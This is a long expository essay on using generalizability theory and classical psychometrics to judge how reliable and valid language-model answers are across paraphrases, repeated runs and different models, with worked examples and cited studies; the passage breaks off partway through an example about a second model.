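Classical test theory puts all random error into a single term, *E*. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, divides that error by source. The researcher first chooses the objects of measurement and then the facets, which are the conditions that can vary from one measurement to the next. In Lee and Harris's example of a writing test, the objects are pupils and the facets are essay topics and raters.

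The analysis has two stages. In a generalizability study, or G study, the researcher collects scores under different combinations of conditions and estimates the variance components, which are the amounts of variance that come from each source. In a decision study, or D study, the researcher uses those estimates to predict how reliable the average score would be with other numbers of topics or raters. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the same kind of prediction for a single facet.

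The universe score is the counterpart of the true score, and is the average over all the conditions that the researcher would accept. Forms only need to be random draws from the same pool of conditions, and don't need the equal averages and equal error variances that strictly parallel forms must have. This looser requirement suits paraphrases, since nobody can make two wordings exactly equivalent.

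For one model, a checker could choose questions as the objects and wordings and runs as the facets. Suppose the checker rewrites every question in the same set of styles, such as formal, casual and inquisitive, runs each version several times in fresh conversations, and awards each reply between 0 and 3 points. Each score is then a sum of five parts:

score = overall average + question + wording + question-by-wording + run

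The question effect is how much better or worse the model does on a question than on average, over all wordings and runs. The wording effect is how much a style raises or lowers scores on every question alike. The question-by-wording effect is how much a style's effect on a particular question differs from that overall effect, as when a style helps on some questions and hurts on others. The run effect is the chance variation between replies to the same prompt. If each question has its own paraphrases instead of a common set of styles, the checker cannot separate the wording effect from the question-by-wording effect.

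Without repeated runs, the checker cannot separate the question-by-wording effect from chance variation. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so they call their estimate of the variance due to the prompt an upper limit.

### Five runs or five wordings

Suppose the G study gives a variance of 0.20 for questions, 0.05 for question-by-wording and 0.05 for runs. For *w* wordings with *r* runs of each, the reliability of the average score is:

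reliability = 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05/*w* + 0.05/(*w* × *r*))

The formula leaves out the wording effect because that effect moves the scores on all questions up or down together and does not change how they compare. The error that remains is called relative error. Someone who cares about the level of the scores, perhaps because of a pass mark, needs the absolute error, which also includes the wording effect.

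| Wordings | Runs of each | Total queries per question | Error variance | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.060 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.020 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 0.012 | 0.94 |
| 1 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.050 | 0.80 |

Running five wordings once each is far better than running one wording five times. If a particular wording tends to make the model misread a question, that tendency is present in every run. Repeating the wording averages out the chance variation but not the misreading, so reliability cannot rise above 0.80. Each new wording has its own question-by-wording effect as well as its own chance variation, so averaging over wordings reduces both kinds of error.

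A checker who used only one wording would unknowingly count the question-by-wording variance of 0.05 as part of the real differences between questions. The average of five runs would then appear to have a reliability of 0.25/0.26, or 0.96, when the figure that allows for wording is 0.77.

These results also depend on the questions. If the questions were more alike, with a variance of 0.05 instead of 0.20, the reliability would be 0.33 for one query and 0.71 for five wordings, even though the errors would be the same size.

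Zhu uses an extreme example to argue against relying on repeated runs. In a pilot with 20 answers, a judge gave identical scores when it marked them a second time. Its run-to-run reliability was therefore 1, and would have been 1 however many of those scores were wrong. Zhu proposes testing three wordings of the marking instruction instead. In simulations of a judge whose scores changed only with the wording, this design gave an average coefficient of 0.865. Three wordings are too few for a precise estimate, though, and the coefficients in the middle 90% of simulated studies ranged from 0.67 to 0.99.

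### Errors that belong to the model

Like a true score, the universe score includes any error that the model makes every time. If the model always gives 1912 as the year Amundsen reached the South Pole (it was 1911), the one-year error is part of the question effect, and adding wordings or runs does not remove it.

Adding models as a facet can separate the first model's mistake from the question effect. If two other models reply 1911, the mistake shows up as a question-by-model effect, because the models differ on this question in a way they do not on others. If all three reply 1912, the mistake stays in the question effect.

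### When differences between questions are the error

The same variance can be signal in one study and error in another. If a researcher wants to know which questions a model handles well, differences between questions are the signal. But if the researcher wants to estimate the model's average accuracy on a subject, those differences are a source of error, because a different sample of questions would have given a different average. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) accordingly treats the variance across questions as one kind of noise and the variance from randomly sampling answers as another.

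Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, used generalizability theory to decide how to allocate a fixed number of queries when estimating a model's accuracy. On MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, about 80% of the variance in estimated accuracy came from the choice of questions and only 2.7% from the prompt. The best plan was to ask as many different questions as possible, then add new wordings once the questions ran out. Asking each question three times in the same wording produced errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large. Asking each question only once worked well until the questions ran out, but when more queries were available, its error was about twice that of the best plan.

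The facet that contributed the most variance differed from task to task. When three models judged whether chatbot responses were safe, the choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance, and differences between judges on particular responses accounted for another 17%. Prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5%. Messing therefore recommends a small pilot study to identify the main sources of variance before buying more queries.

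### A simulated study with several models

In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial for applied linguists, Kishore (2026) uses three facets at once. Kishore simulated ratings of 120 requests in which learners of English asked a professor for more time. Three models rated each request from 0 to 5, using four wordings of the same marking instructions and five runs of each combination, for a total of 7,200 ratings. Three simulated human raters added 360 more. Kishore chose the variances in advance, so the results illustrate the method but are not evidence of how real models behave.

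Most researchers would first check whether repeated runs agree. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement coefficient that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was between 0.91 and 0.94 for each combination of model and wording. By the usual standards, every combination looked very reliable.

The G study showed that requests accounted for 67.5% of the variance. The largest source of error was the request-by-model effect, at 9.5%, which means that the models disagreed about which requests were better. Variation between runs accounted for only 6.7%, yet it was the only error that the first check could detect. The D study gave these predictions:

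| Wordings | Models | Runs | Ratings per request | Reliability for ranking requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 60 | 0.94 |

A single rating had a reliability of 0.74, compared with the 0.93 estimated from repeated runs. The estimate from repeated runs is higher because it counts everything that stays the same between runs as signal, including the quirks of one model and one wording. Two wordings with two models were better than four wordings with one model. Repeating every run five times, which increased the number of ratings from 12 to 60, added only 0.01 to the reliability.

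These figures are for ranking the requests. When the requests are judged against a fixed standard, differences in strictness between models and between wordings also count as error, and the reliability of a single rating was only 0.67. Kishore adds that three models and four wordings are too few to measure these differences well. The estimated variance between models was 0.077, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Because wordings are easy to add, the tutorial recommends using six to ten, after two experts have checked that they are equivalent.

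The coefficient also depends on whether the researcher wants to generalise to other models. If the three models are a sample of all the models that could have been used, their disagreements count as error. If the researcher only wants to know how these three models rate the requests on average, the models are a fixed facet, and their disagreements about particular requests become part of the score being estimated. For the design with four wordings, three models and one run, treating the models as fixed raised the reliability from 0.93 to 0.98 on the same ratings.

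Kishore had also made the simulated models favour longer requests more than the human raters did. The bias was common to all models, wordings and runs, so the G study counted it as a real difference between requests, which increased the apparent reliability. The usual comparisons with the human raters did not reveal it either. The models' average ratings correlated at 0.88 with the humans', and the overall averages were almost equal.

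To find the bias, Kishore subtracted the human ratings from the model ratings and checked whether the difference depended on length. The models gave an extra 0.23 points for each additional 9.5 words (one standard deviation of length). If more proficient learners wrote longer requests, a researcher using the model ratings could easily have mistaken this bias for a benefit of proficiency.

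## How paraphrases differ from test forms and models from test takers

The formulas for parallel-forms reliability depend on assumptions about tests and test takers. Paraphrase checks violate some of these assumptions and meet others better than a school test can. Most of the differences make a model's answers look more dependable than they are, but a few make them look less dependable.

### Rewording one item instead of choosing new ones

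Two forms of an arithmetic test contain different items. Form A might include 7 × 8 and Form B 6 × 9, both from the much larger set of problems that pupils should be able to solve. Paraphrases are different wordings of the same problem, such as "What is 7 × 8?" and "Multiply seven by eight."

A paraphrase check always repeats the same item in different words, which changes what counts as random error. If only Form A of a test asks for 7 × 8, a pupil who thinks the answer is 54 loses a mark on that form but not on Form B, which lowers the correlation between the forms. If both forms asked for 7 × 8 in different words, the pupil would lose a mark on each, and the mistake would be part of the true score. In a paraphrase check, a false belief about a single fact can therefore look like consistency.

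Questionnaires whose items are near copies of one another have the same problem. Boyle (1991), in *Does item homogeneity indicate internal consistency or item redundancy in psychometric scales?*, called "internal consistency" a misnomer because a high value may only mean that the items are rephrasings of essentially the same item. According to *Grammatical Redundancy in Scales*, even very short questionnaires with nearly identically worded items easily reach the usual reliability thresholds, but they cover less of the subject. *Extending the Technology Acceptance Model*, a survey of nursing and midwifery students in Ghana, reports an internal consistency of 0.957 for its items on perceived usefulness and attributes part of the high reliability across its scales to items that closely paraphrase one another.

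To see the size of the effect, suppose that the scores on any one item have a variance of 100, of which 30 comes from a trait that all the items measure, 50 from that item's specific content, and 20 from random error. A researcher can average ten different items or ten paraphrases of one item.

| | Ten different items | Ten paraphrases of one item |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between any two | 0.30 | 0.80 |
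| Reliability of the average | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Correlation of the average with the trait | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Averaging different items cuts the item-specific variance from 50 to 5 because their peculiarities partly cancel. Averaging paraphrases of one item leaves it at 50 because they share the same peculiarities. The paraphrases therefore look much more reliable but are a much worse measure of the trait.

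Followers of the psychologist Raymond Cattell call the result a "bloated specific", meaning something specific to one item that has been inflated to look like a broad trait. *Self-pathology, the five-factor model, and bloated specific factors* illustrates the effect in data from 1,553 people. Some studies had suggested that problems with a person's sense of self fall outside the standard five-factor model of personality. The paper replicates that result but shows that a factor can fall outside a broader domain simply because researchers include many closely related scales, in this case 15.

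The usual statistics may not reveal the problem. Ferrando and Morales-Vives (2023) explain why in *Is it quality, is it redundancy, or is model inadequacy?*, using factor analysis, which estimates how strongly each item reflects a common trait. This strength is the item's loading. If only the trait links two items, their correlation should equal the product of their loadings. Suppose two items have loadings of 0.6, which implies a correlation of 0.36, but their similar wording raises it to 0.50. The analysis can account for most of the excess by raising both loadings to about 0.7. The items then look like better measures of the trait than they are, and little unexplained correlation remains for the researcher to notice.

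Ferrando and Morales-Vives also distinguish redundancy from narrowness. A questionnaire about a narrow trait can have highly consistent items without any of them being redundant. Someone who only wants to test whether a model knows who reached the South Pole first loses nothing by asking about that alone, because the item-specific part is what they want to measure. But someone who tries twenty wordings of one question about kidney disease and concludes that the model knows medicine is in the same position as the researcher with ten paraphrases.

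### The attenuation paradox

In 1954 the psychologist Jane Loevinger named a related problem the "attenuation paradox": raising a test's reliability can lower its validity. Engelhard (1993), in *What is The Attenuation Paradox?*, traces it to Harold Gulliksen in 1945 and explains it with an argument that Ledyard Tucker published in 1946. Suppose all the items on a test are equally difficult and perfectly reliable. Each pupil will then pass every item or fail every item, so the only possible scores are zero and full marks.

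Suppose pupils' ability follows a bell curve and half of them pass each item on a ten-item test. If two items typically correlate at 0.33, the test has a reliability of 0.83, and in the kind of model that Tucker used, its scores correlate at 0.89 with ability. If the items were perfectly reliable, the test's reliability would be 1, but its scores would correlate at only 0.80 with ability, because they would only divide the pupils into a better half and a worse half. This is compatible with the rule that validity cannot exceed the square root of reliability, since the rule sets only an upper limit, which rises from 0.91 to 1 while the actual correlation falls.

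Psychometricians disagreed about how much the attenuation paradox mattered. In *Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox*, Engelhard notes that Gulliksen left the paradox out of his 1950 textbook, that Tucker accepted it but still thought item reliabilities were safer too high than too low, and that Lloyd Humphreys took it as a reason to reject true-score theory.

Some psychologists now use the name for the narrowing of a test's content. In *The Road to Hell Is Paved With Good Intentions*, Steger, Jankowsky and colleagues (2022) use it for cases where test makers keep only the items that correlate most strongly with one another and so leave out parts of the construct. In an example from the Personality Project, four items each correlate at 0.20 with an outcome. If the items correlate at 0.30 with one another, their internal consistency is 0.63 and their sum correlates at 0.29 with the outcome.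 If they correlate at only 0.10 with one another, their internal consistency falls to 0.31, but the sum's correlation with the outcome rises to 0.35 because each item adds more information that the others lack.

Ten paraphrases that always get the same answer are like Tucker's perfectly reliable items. The model is right on all ten or wrong on all ten, so nine of the wordings add no information. The check is informative only if some wordings could have produced a different answer. A checker who cleans up the set by dropping wordings that cause disagreement will therefore raise the agreement rate but make the check less useful.

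### Grades of equivalence

Test makers have several standards for how alike two forms must be. Lee and Harris define most of them by the relation between people's true scores on the two forms. In this table, two pupils have true scores of 20 and 30 on Form A.

| Grade | The two pupils' true scores on Form B | Size of random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly parallel | 20 and 30 | Same on both forms |
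| Tau-equivalent | 20 and 30 | May differ |
| Essentially tau-equivalent | Both shifted equally, such as 18 and 28 | May differ |
| Congeneric | Any linear relation, such as 14 and 22 | May differ |
| Randomly parallel | No fixed relation | May differ |

Psychometricians use the Greek letter tau for the true score. In the congeneric example, a test taker's true score on Form B is 0.8 times their true score on Form A, minus 2. Generalizability theory uses randomly parallel forms, which are random draws from the same pool of items or conditions. Lee and Harris call strictly parallel forms "classically parallel" and reserve "strictly parallel" for forms whose items have identical parameters in item response theory.

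The grade affects what the correlation between two forms means. For strictly parallel forms, it equals the reliability of either form. True scores on congeneric forms still correlate perfectly, but the forms may differ in reliability, and then:

corr(*X*₁, *X*₂) = √(reliability of Form A × reliability of Form B)

If the reliabilities are 0.90 and 0.70, the correlation is 0.79, which is too low for Form A and too high for Form B.

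A school can check these conditions using pupils' scores. Strictly parallel forms must have the same average and variance, and if there are three or more, every pair must have the same correlation. But meeting these conditions does not prove that two forms measure the same thing, since a spelling test and an arithmetic test could happen to have the same average and variance.

In a paraphrase check, a person or a model usually judges equivalence by reading the wordings, as in the screening by Faghih and colleagues. Readers can notice when two questions ask for different things, but they are worse at noticing when one is harder. "How many days are there in a fortnight?" and "How many days are there in two weeks?" mean the same thing, but only the first requires knowing what a fortnight is. Small changes can also alter the meaning. "Who led the first expedition to reach the South Pole?" has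 one answer, but if a paraphraser shortens it to "Who led the first expedition to the South Pole?", a model could reasonably name someone who set out for the Pole earlier and turned back.

Answer data can reveal differences that readers miss. In *RoParQ*, Minjoon Choi (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each write one paraphrase per question for about 13,000 multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and 18,500 on maths. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, then answered every version with the options in eight different orders.

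| Wording | Accuracy, general knowledge | Accuracy, maths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.5% | 59.7% |
| Paraphrase by Gemini | 77.0% | 53.8% |
| Paraphrase by Claude | 79.2% | 58.2% |

Choi takes these figures as a sign that the paraphrases were good. The figures for general knowledge are close, but Gemini's versions of the maths questions were about six percentage points harder than the originals. With so many questions, that gap is too large to be chance, so the maths versions were not parallel to the originals or even tau-equivalent. The averages do not show whether Gemini sometimes changed the meaning or only made the questions harder to follow.

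Paraphrases that differ in difficulty or meaning make answers look less stable than they would with equivalent wordings, while nearly identical paraphrases make them look more stable. Someone without an answer key can't compare accuracy across wordings, but can check how often each style of rewording produces an answer that differs from the majority. A style that does so unusually often is worth examining.

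### Errors that several wordings share

The classical assumption that errors on one form are unrelated to errors on the other is plausible when the forms use different items, but less so for paraphrases, which share nearly all their content and pass through the same model parameters.

A model that makes the same mistake on every suitable wording has a stable bias, but errors can also affect many of the wordings in a particular check and few outside it. Suppose the phrase "race to the Pole" makes a model more likely to wrongly answer "Scott", and a paraphrasing program uses this phrase in six of ten versions. The errors on those six versions will tend to occur together.

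The covariance between two wordings is then larger than the variance of the true scores:

cov(*X*₁, *X*₂) = var(*T*) + cov(*E*₁, *E*₂)

Suppose that, over many questions, true scores have a variance of 60 and errors a variance of 40, so the reliability is 0.60. If the errors on two wordings correlate at 0.3, their covariance is 12. The correlation between scores on the two wordings is then (60 + 12)/100, or 0.72, so the check overstates the reliability.

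Adding wordings also helps less. With *k* wordings whose errors all correlate at *ρ*, the error variance of the average score is:

var(*E*) × (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*k*)

If the errors of ten wordings correlate at 0.3, the error variance of their average score is 37% of that for a single wording, compared with 10% if the errors were independent. Averaging ten such wordings therefore reduces error less than averaging three independent ones, and adding more wordings with the same correlation can't bring the error variance below 30% of that for a single wording.

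The problem may be worse when a model writes its own paraphrases. Suppose a user asks, "Who was the first American in space?" The answer is Alan Shepard, who flew in 1961 but did not orbit the Earth. A model that takes "in space" to mean "in orbit" might write paraphrases such as "Which American was the first to orbit the Earth?" and answer "John Glenn" to all of them. That answer is correct for the paraphrases but not for the user's question. If the same model checks whether the paraphrases are equivalent to the original question, it will probably accept them.

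Yang and colleagues had each model rephrase its own questions, while Choi had Llama answer questions that other models had reworded. But Choi also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each of which had written a third of the wordings it answered. Claude was the most consistent of the ten models on both general knowledge and maths. It was also among the most accurate, so its consistency may be unrelated to having written some of the wordings. Leaving out each model's own paraphrases would be a simple way to check.

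### Mr Brown and the fresh conversation

A true score is an average over endless repetitions of a test, but psychologists can seldom test anyone more than a few times. To give the idea meaning for a single person, Lord and Novick borrowed a thought experiment from the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld (1959). Someone asks a Mr Brown whether he is in favour of the United Nations, then "washes his brains" and asks again, many times over. Mr Brown is unsure, so he sometimes says yes and sometimes no, and his true score is the share of times he says yes.

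The washing is necessary because asking people the same thing repeatedly changes them. Mr Brown might remember his first answer, think the question over or get bored. When psychologists give people two full test forms, they have to assume that memory, practice and tiredness make no difference. The thought experiment doesn't need this assumption because the washing returns Mr Brown to the state he was in before the first question.

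This is an ordinary procedure with a language model, because a new conversation uses the same weights as the last one and normally contains no trace of it. In 1966, the psychologist William Rozeboom suggested another version of the thought experiment, in which many copies of each person take the test once each. Companies that offer language models do run many copies of the same weights at the same time.

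Testing a model in fresh conversations therefore fits the definition of a true score better than retesting a person does, and it lets researchers estimate a true score for a single model and question. If a model replies "Amundsen" in 280 of 400 independent runs of the same prompt, the estimated share is 70%, with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/400), or 2.3 percentage points. Psychologists can't get independent repetitions from Mr Brown, so they have to study differences between people instead.

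The conversations have to be fresh. Some chatbots store notes about a user from one conversation to the next, which can make answers look more stable, as memory does in people. If the provider updates the model halfway through a check, the answers may look less stable than either version's answers would on their own.

Washing Mr Brown's brain removes only the effects of the experiment. He keeps the opinions he came with, just as a model keeps whatever it learned in training, including any false beliefs.

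### Repeating a prompt with random sampling switched off

Lazarsfeld's thought experiment leaves it unclear why Mr Brown's answers would vary if he is in exactly the same state each time. A model's answers vary because of random sampling. Deterministic decoding switches this sampling off, so the model always takes the most probable next piece of text.

The same prompt then always produces the same answer, right or wrong, apart from small rounding differences in the computation. If scores vary across the questions, the correlation between test and retest is 1, but this results from the setting and would be the same for a very bad model.

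Deterministic decoding also hides how close a decision was. Suppose a model about to name the explorer gives "Amundsen" a probability of 51% and "Scott" 49%. Random sampling would produce each name in about half of the runs, but deterministic decoding would produce "Amundsen" every time, just as it would if the probability of "Amundsen" were 99%.

Lee and Harris describe a milder case of the same effect. Item response theory essentially treats a test form as fixed, so its reliability coefficients should be higher than those of theories that let the items change. Deterministic decoding with an unchanged prompt holds everything constant.

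With random sampling off, something else has to vary for the check to reveal anything. Choi turned sampling off when collecting Llama's answers but shuffled the options into eight different orders. The model answered 59.7% of the maths questions correctly in their original wording, averaged over the eight orders, but got only 38.0% right in all eight. These figures imply that the order of the options decided whether the model was right on at least about a quarter of the questions. If Choi had repeated a single order eight times, all of these answers would have looked stable.

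### The average answer and the correct answer

Classical test theory has its roots in astronomy. An astronomer who measures a planet's position many times gets slightly different results. If the differences come from many small, independent disturbances, the average of the measurements will approach the planet's real position. The astronomer has to assume that the errors average zero, and a misaligned telescope would make that assumption false. In classical test theory, errors average zero by definition, because the true score is defined as the average.

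This change matters little for Mr Brown's opinion of the United Nations, which has no obvious correct value apart from his own answers. But a factual question, as with the planet, has a correct answer that doesn't depend on the average of a model's responses. For example, Amundsen reached the South Pole first even if a model usually gives another name.

Treating the correct value as the true score violates the theory's requirement that errors average zero at every true score. In an example based on one by Lord and Novick, a test for Alzheimer's disease detects 80% of the people who have the disease and gives a false alarm for 30% of those who do not. A positive result counts as 1 and a negative result as 0. The correct value, or "platonic" true score, is 1 for everyone who has the disease and 0 for everyone else. The average results are 0.80 and 0.30, so the errors measured from the platonic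 scores average −0.20 in people with the disease and +0.30 in people without it.

Contrary to the theory's assumptions, these errors do not average zero and are correlated with the true scores. If half of the people have the disease, the correlation between the platonic scores and the errors is −0.50. A negative correlation is unavoidable when only two results are possible, because an error can only lower a correct value of 1 or raise a correct value of 0.

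Donald Klein and Anne Cleary pointed out this kind of conflict in 1967. Philip Levy disputed their argument and wrote in 1969 that "nothing, not even real data, can contradict classical test theory", since its basic equations are true by definition. In *A Congeneric Model for Platonic True Scores* (1971), Jöreskog, Linn and Werts tried to resolve the dispute with a model for items that have only two possible scores. True scores in their model also take only two values, but errors average zero and are unrelated to the true scores. In the Alzheimer's example, the model requires those values to be 0.80 and 0.30 rather than the correct 1 and 0.

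The same figures could describe a model that answers yes-or-no questions. Suppose it says yes to 80% of the wordings when the correct answer is yes, and to 30% when the correct answer is no. Testing more paraphrases will bring the checker's estimate closer to 80% or 30%, not to the correct values of 100% and 0%. Anyone who reads 80% as the chance that yes is correct is assuming, without having checked, that the model has no systematic error.

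### Training models to answer paraphrases alike

People normally don't train for a reliability study, but developers can train a model to do better on a paraphrase check. Choi tried this with three small models released between 2023 and 2025. The training examples included instructions to restate the question in the model's own words, write a paraphrase, and check that the same option was still correct before answering.

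For training and testing, Choi kept only the questions on which the original Llama 3.1 8B had been inconsistent, meaning that it got exactly one or two of the three wordings right in all eight orders of the options. This left 3,134 general-knowledge questions and 7,140 maths questions, of which 15% were for the final test.

Choi measured consistency as the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the three wordings of a question. The published score, XParaCon, is the negative base-2 logarithm of the average standard deviation, so it rises by 1 when that average halves. This table converts the scores back into standard deviations, where lower values mean more consistent answers.

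| Model and questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Standard deviation before | Standard deviation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, general | 78.1% | 79.8% | 22.0 points | 16.2 points |
| Mistral 7B, general | 69.7% | 73.5% | 15.8 points | 13.8 points |
| Qwen 3 4B, general | 80.2% | 82.1% | 13.9 points | 13.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 73.8% | 68.5% | 26.4 points | 20.1 points |
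| Mistral 7B, maths | 34.4% | 40.5% | 15.1 points | 16.3 points |
| Qwen 3 4B, maths | 94.2% | 95.1% | 4.5 points | 3.5 points |

In four of the six cases, the models became more consistent and more accurate. On maths, however, Llama became more consistent but less accurate, which Choi sees as a possible trade-off, while Mistral became more accurate but slightly less consistent. Before training, Mistral answered the maths questions more consistently than Llama, although it got less than half as many right.

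The gains in consistency may not all come from the training. Choi tested the trained models with a prompt that told them to write a paraphrase first, and the untrained models with one that did not. Choi also chose questions on which the original Llama had been inconsistent, so almost any change to the model or its prompt would probably make it look more consistent, just as pupils chosen for an unusually bad mark tend to do better next time. Llama did have the largest reductions in standard deviation.

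Training a model for consistency resembles coaching a pupil for an exam. A tutor can teach arithmetic or teach the pupil to recognise phrases examiners often use. Both can raise the pupil's marks on every form of the test and make them more alike, but only the first helps with sums that look different. Similarly, a model may become more consistent because it understands questions better or because it has learned to settle on one answer.

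Suppose a model's answers to each of 100 questions split 60/40 between two options, one of which is correct. A developer then trains it to always give its more common answer to each question. If that answer is correct for 70 of the questions, average accuracy rises from 54% to 70%. If it is correct for only 30, accuracy falls from 46% to 30%. In both cases, the agreement rate rises from 0.52 to 1.

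Even the successful training makes paraphrase checks less useful. Before it, a user would have seen the answers to all 100 questions change with the wording and known to doubt them. Afterwards, all 100 answers are stable, but 30 are wrong, and the check cannot distinguish them from the 70 that are right. A developer who trains a model this way should therefore remeasure how often its right and wrong answers are stable, because the old rates no longer apply.

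Exam boards limit the effects of coaching by keeping some forms secret. Choi held back questions in a similar way, but the same two models wrote the paraphrases for both training and testing. The trained models might be less consistent when people ask questions in their own words. Developers could test this by holding back whole styles of rewording from training, such as hurried messages with spelling mistakes.

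## Evidence of validity that rewording cannot supply

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, define reliability as agreement between two efforts to measure the same trait "through maximally similar methods", and validity as agreement between two attempts to measure it "through maximally different methods". Since methods can be more or less alike, Campbell and Fiske treat reliability and validity as regions on a continuum. Agreement between two halves of a test is slightly nearer the validity end than agreement between two sittings of the same test in a row, because the halves contain different items.

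Repeating a prompt lies at the similar end of this continuum. Rewording the question is only a little further along, because the model, its training data and the content of the question stay the same. Asking a different model is a larger step, and consulting the historical record is larger still. Scott's diary records that his party found Amundsen's tent at the Pole. This is strong evidence because Scott did not rely on Amundsen's account and would have preferred a different result. Ten encyclopedia articles based on Amundsen's account would add much less.

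### Separating a trait from the way it is measured

Campbell and Fiske recommend measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and putting all the correlations in one matrix. One of their examples comes from a 1934 study by Kelley and Krey, in which schoolchildren rated one another and took a word-association test. The table shows two of the traits, with reliabilities in brackets.

| | Courtesy, peer ratings | Honesty, peer ratings | Courtesy, word test | Honesty, word test |
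|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtesy, peer ratings | (0.82) | | | |
| Honesty, peer ratings | 0.74 | (0.80) | | |
| Courtesy, word test | 0.13 | 0.14 | (0.28) | |
| Honesty, word test | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.27 | (0.38) |

The peer ratings of courtesy are reliable (0.82), but they correlate at only 0.13 with courtesy on the word test. They correlate at 0.74 with peer ratings of honesty, a different trait. The children may have rated classmates they liked highly on everything, which psychologists call a halo effect. The word test's low reliability (0.28) partly explains the weak correlation between the two courtesy measures, but with these reliabilities they could still correlate at up to 0.48.

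For a measure to be valid, Campbell and Fiske expect the correlation between two methods of measuring the same trait to be clearly above zero. It should also be higher than the correlations between different traits, whether those are measured by the same method or different ones. The pattern of correlations among traits should also be the same for every method. Courtesy clearly fails the second condition, since even honesty ratings correlate slightly more with courtesy on the word test (0.14) than courtesy ratings do (0.13).

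### When no adequate criterion exists

Psychologists had often validated tests against a criterion, such as later job performance. No single criterion is good enough for a construct like anxiety, and a psychiatrist's rating may be less accurate than the test. In "Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed deriving predictions from a theory of the construct and testing them. If a questionnaire measures anxiety, people should score higher just before an operation than a month after it, and their scores should be only weakly related to their vocabulary. Cronbach and Meehl called the relations between constructs and observations a nomological network. When a prediction fails, the test may not measure anxiety, the theory may be wrong, or the study may have been flawed.

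Campbell and Fiske quote the view that successful predictions about very different criteria support a test more than predictions about very similar behaviour. The same applies to an AI answer that nobody can yet verify. Suppose a model dates an undated letter from an Antarctic expedition to January 1912. A historian can check whether the letter's paper was on sale by then, whether the weather it describes matches the expedition's log, and whether the people it mentions were in camp. A wrong date could fail any of these checks. Asking the question in ten different wordings would show only whether the model repeats the date.

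The letter has a definite date even if nobody ever learns it, but what counts as anxiety depends partly on one's theory of anxiety. Oesterheld's question about insect consciousness is closer to the anxiety case, because experts disagree about which observations would answer it.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applies the idea to benchmarks, the question sets used to compare models. A high score on a mathematics benchmark shows that a model can answer those questions, but users want to know whether it can do mathematics. Kearns argues that many imperfect benchmarks together can estimate an ability better than any one of them. But when researchers extracted common factors from many benchmark scores, the main factor largely reflected model size. Larger models do better on almost everything, so two benchmarks can agree without measuring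 the same specific ability. Kearns therefore built a statistical model that estimates the effect of size separately from the abilities.

### Verifying a sample of the stable answers

When people can verify some answers, they can directly measure how often the stable ones are right. They first set a rule for stability, such as the same answer to ten wordings of a question, and apply it to every question. They then verify a random sample of the stable answers. If 176 out of 200 are right, the estimated accuracy is 88%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 83% to 92%.

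If every answer in the sample is right, the earlier formula for unanimous paraphrases gives an upper limit on the error rate. With 59 verified answers and no mistakes, at most 5% of the stable answers are wrong, at 95% confidence. The checker should verify some unstable answers too, because if they are also right 88% of the time, the stability check has not helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

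The result applies to a particular model, prompt and kind of question. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed the work of 53 students who asked OpenAI models graduate-level science questions with four options, repeating each question 50 times. The table covers answers on which at least 80% of the 50 runs agreed.

| Model | Instruction | Share of results with at least 80% agreement | Share of those that were wrong |
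|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Answer directly | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Answer directly | 59–67% | 36–43% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Reason step by step | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | Answer directly | 77% | 48% |

Asking GPT-4.1-mini to reason made its high-agreement answers more accurate, so an error rate measured with one prompt would be misleading for the other. The students wrote their own prompts, so the experiment is also a rough test of rewording. GPT-4.1 was consistently wrong on 28% of the questions for every student who tried them, although only 2.5 students tried each question on average.

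A larger difficulty is that the questions people can verify are rarely a random sample of the questions they care about. The verifiable ones tend to be easier, older and better covered in the training data. In the earlier example, the model got 80% of the questions right, and its stable answers were right 90% of the time. If it gets only half of the harder questions right, its stable answers are right 70% of the time, even if right and wrong answers are each as stable as before. If the share of its wrong answers that are stable also rises from 40% to 60%, that figure falls to 61%.

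The correlation between different models' errors can also change. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares the forecasts of four Claude and two Qwen models for events before and after the end of their training data. The average correlation between two models' squared errors rose from 0.42 for the earlier events to 0.62 for the later ones. Someone who had tested the models only on the earlier events would have underestimated how strongly their errors correlate on the later ones.

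Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, trained a program on labelled examples to recognise false claims that two models both accept. It had an AUROC of 0.82 on claims from the datasets it was trained on, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on claims from new datasets.

A checker can look for such changes by sorting the verified questions by difficulty or date. If stable answers become less accurate as questions get harder or newer, the average overstates accuracy on questions that are harder or newer than those verified. For forecasts, a checker can also record the answers now and mark them once the outcomes are known.

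### How much a second model adds

A second model can add more evidence of validity than another paraphrase can, if it makes different mistakes. The model in the earlier example had 760 stable right answers and 80 stable wrong ones. Suppose a second model gives the same answer in 85% of the cases where the first is right.

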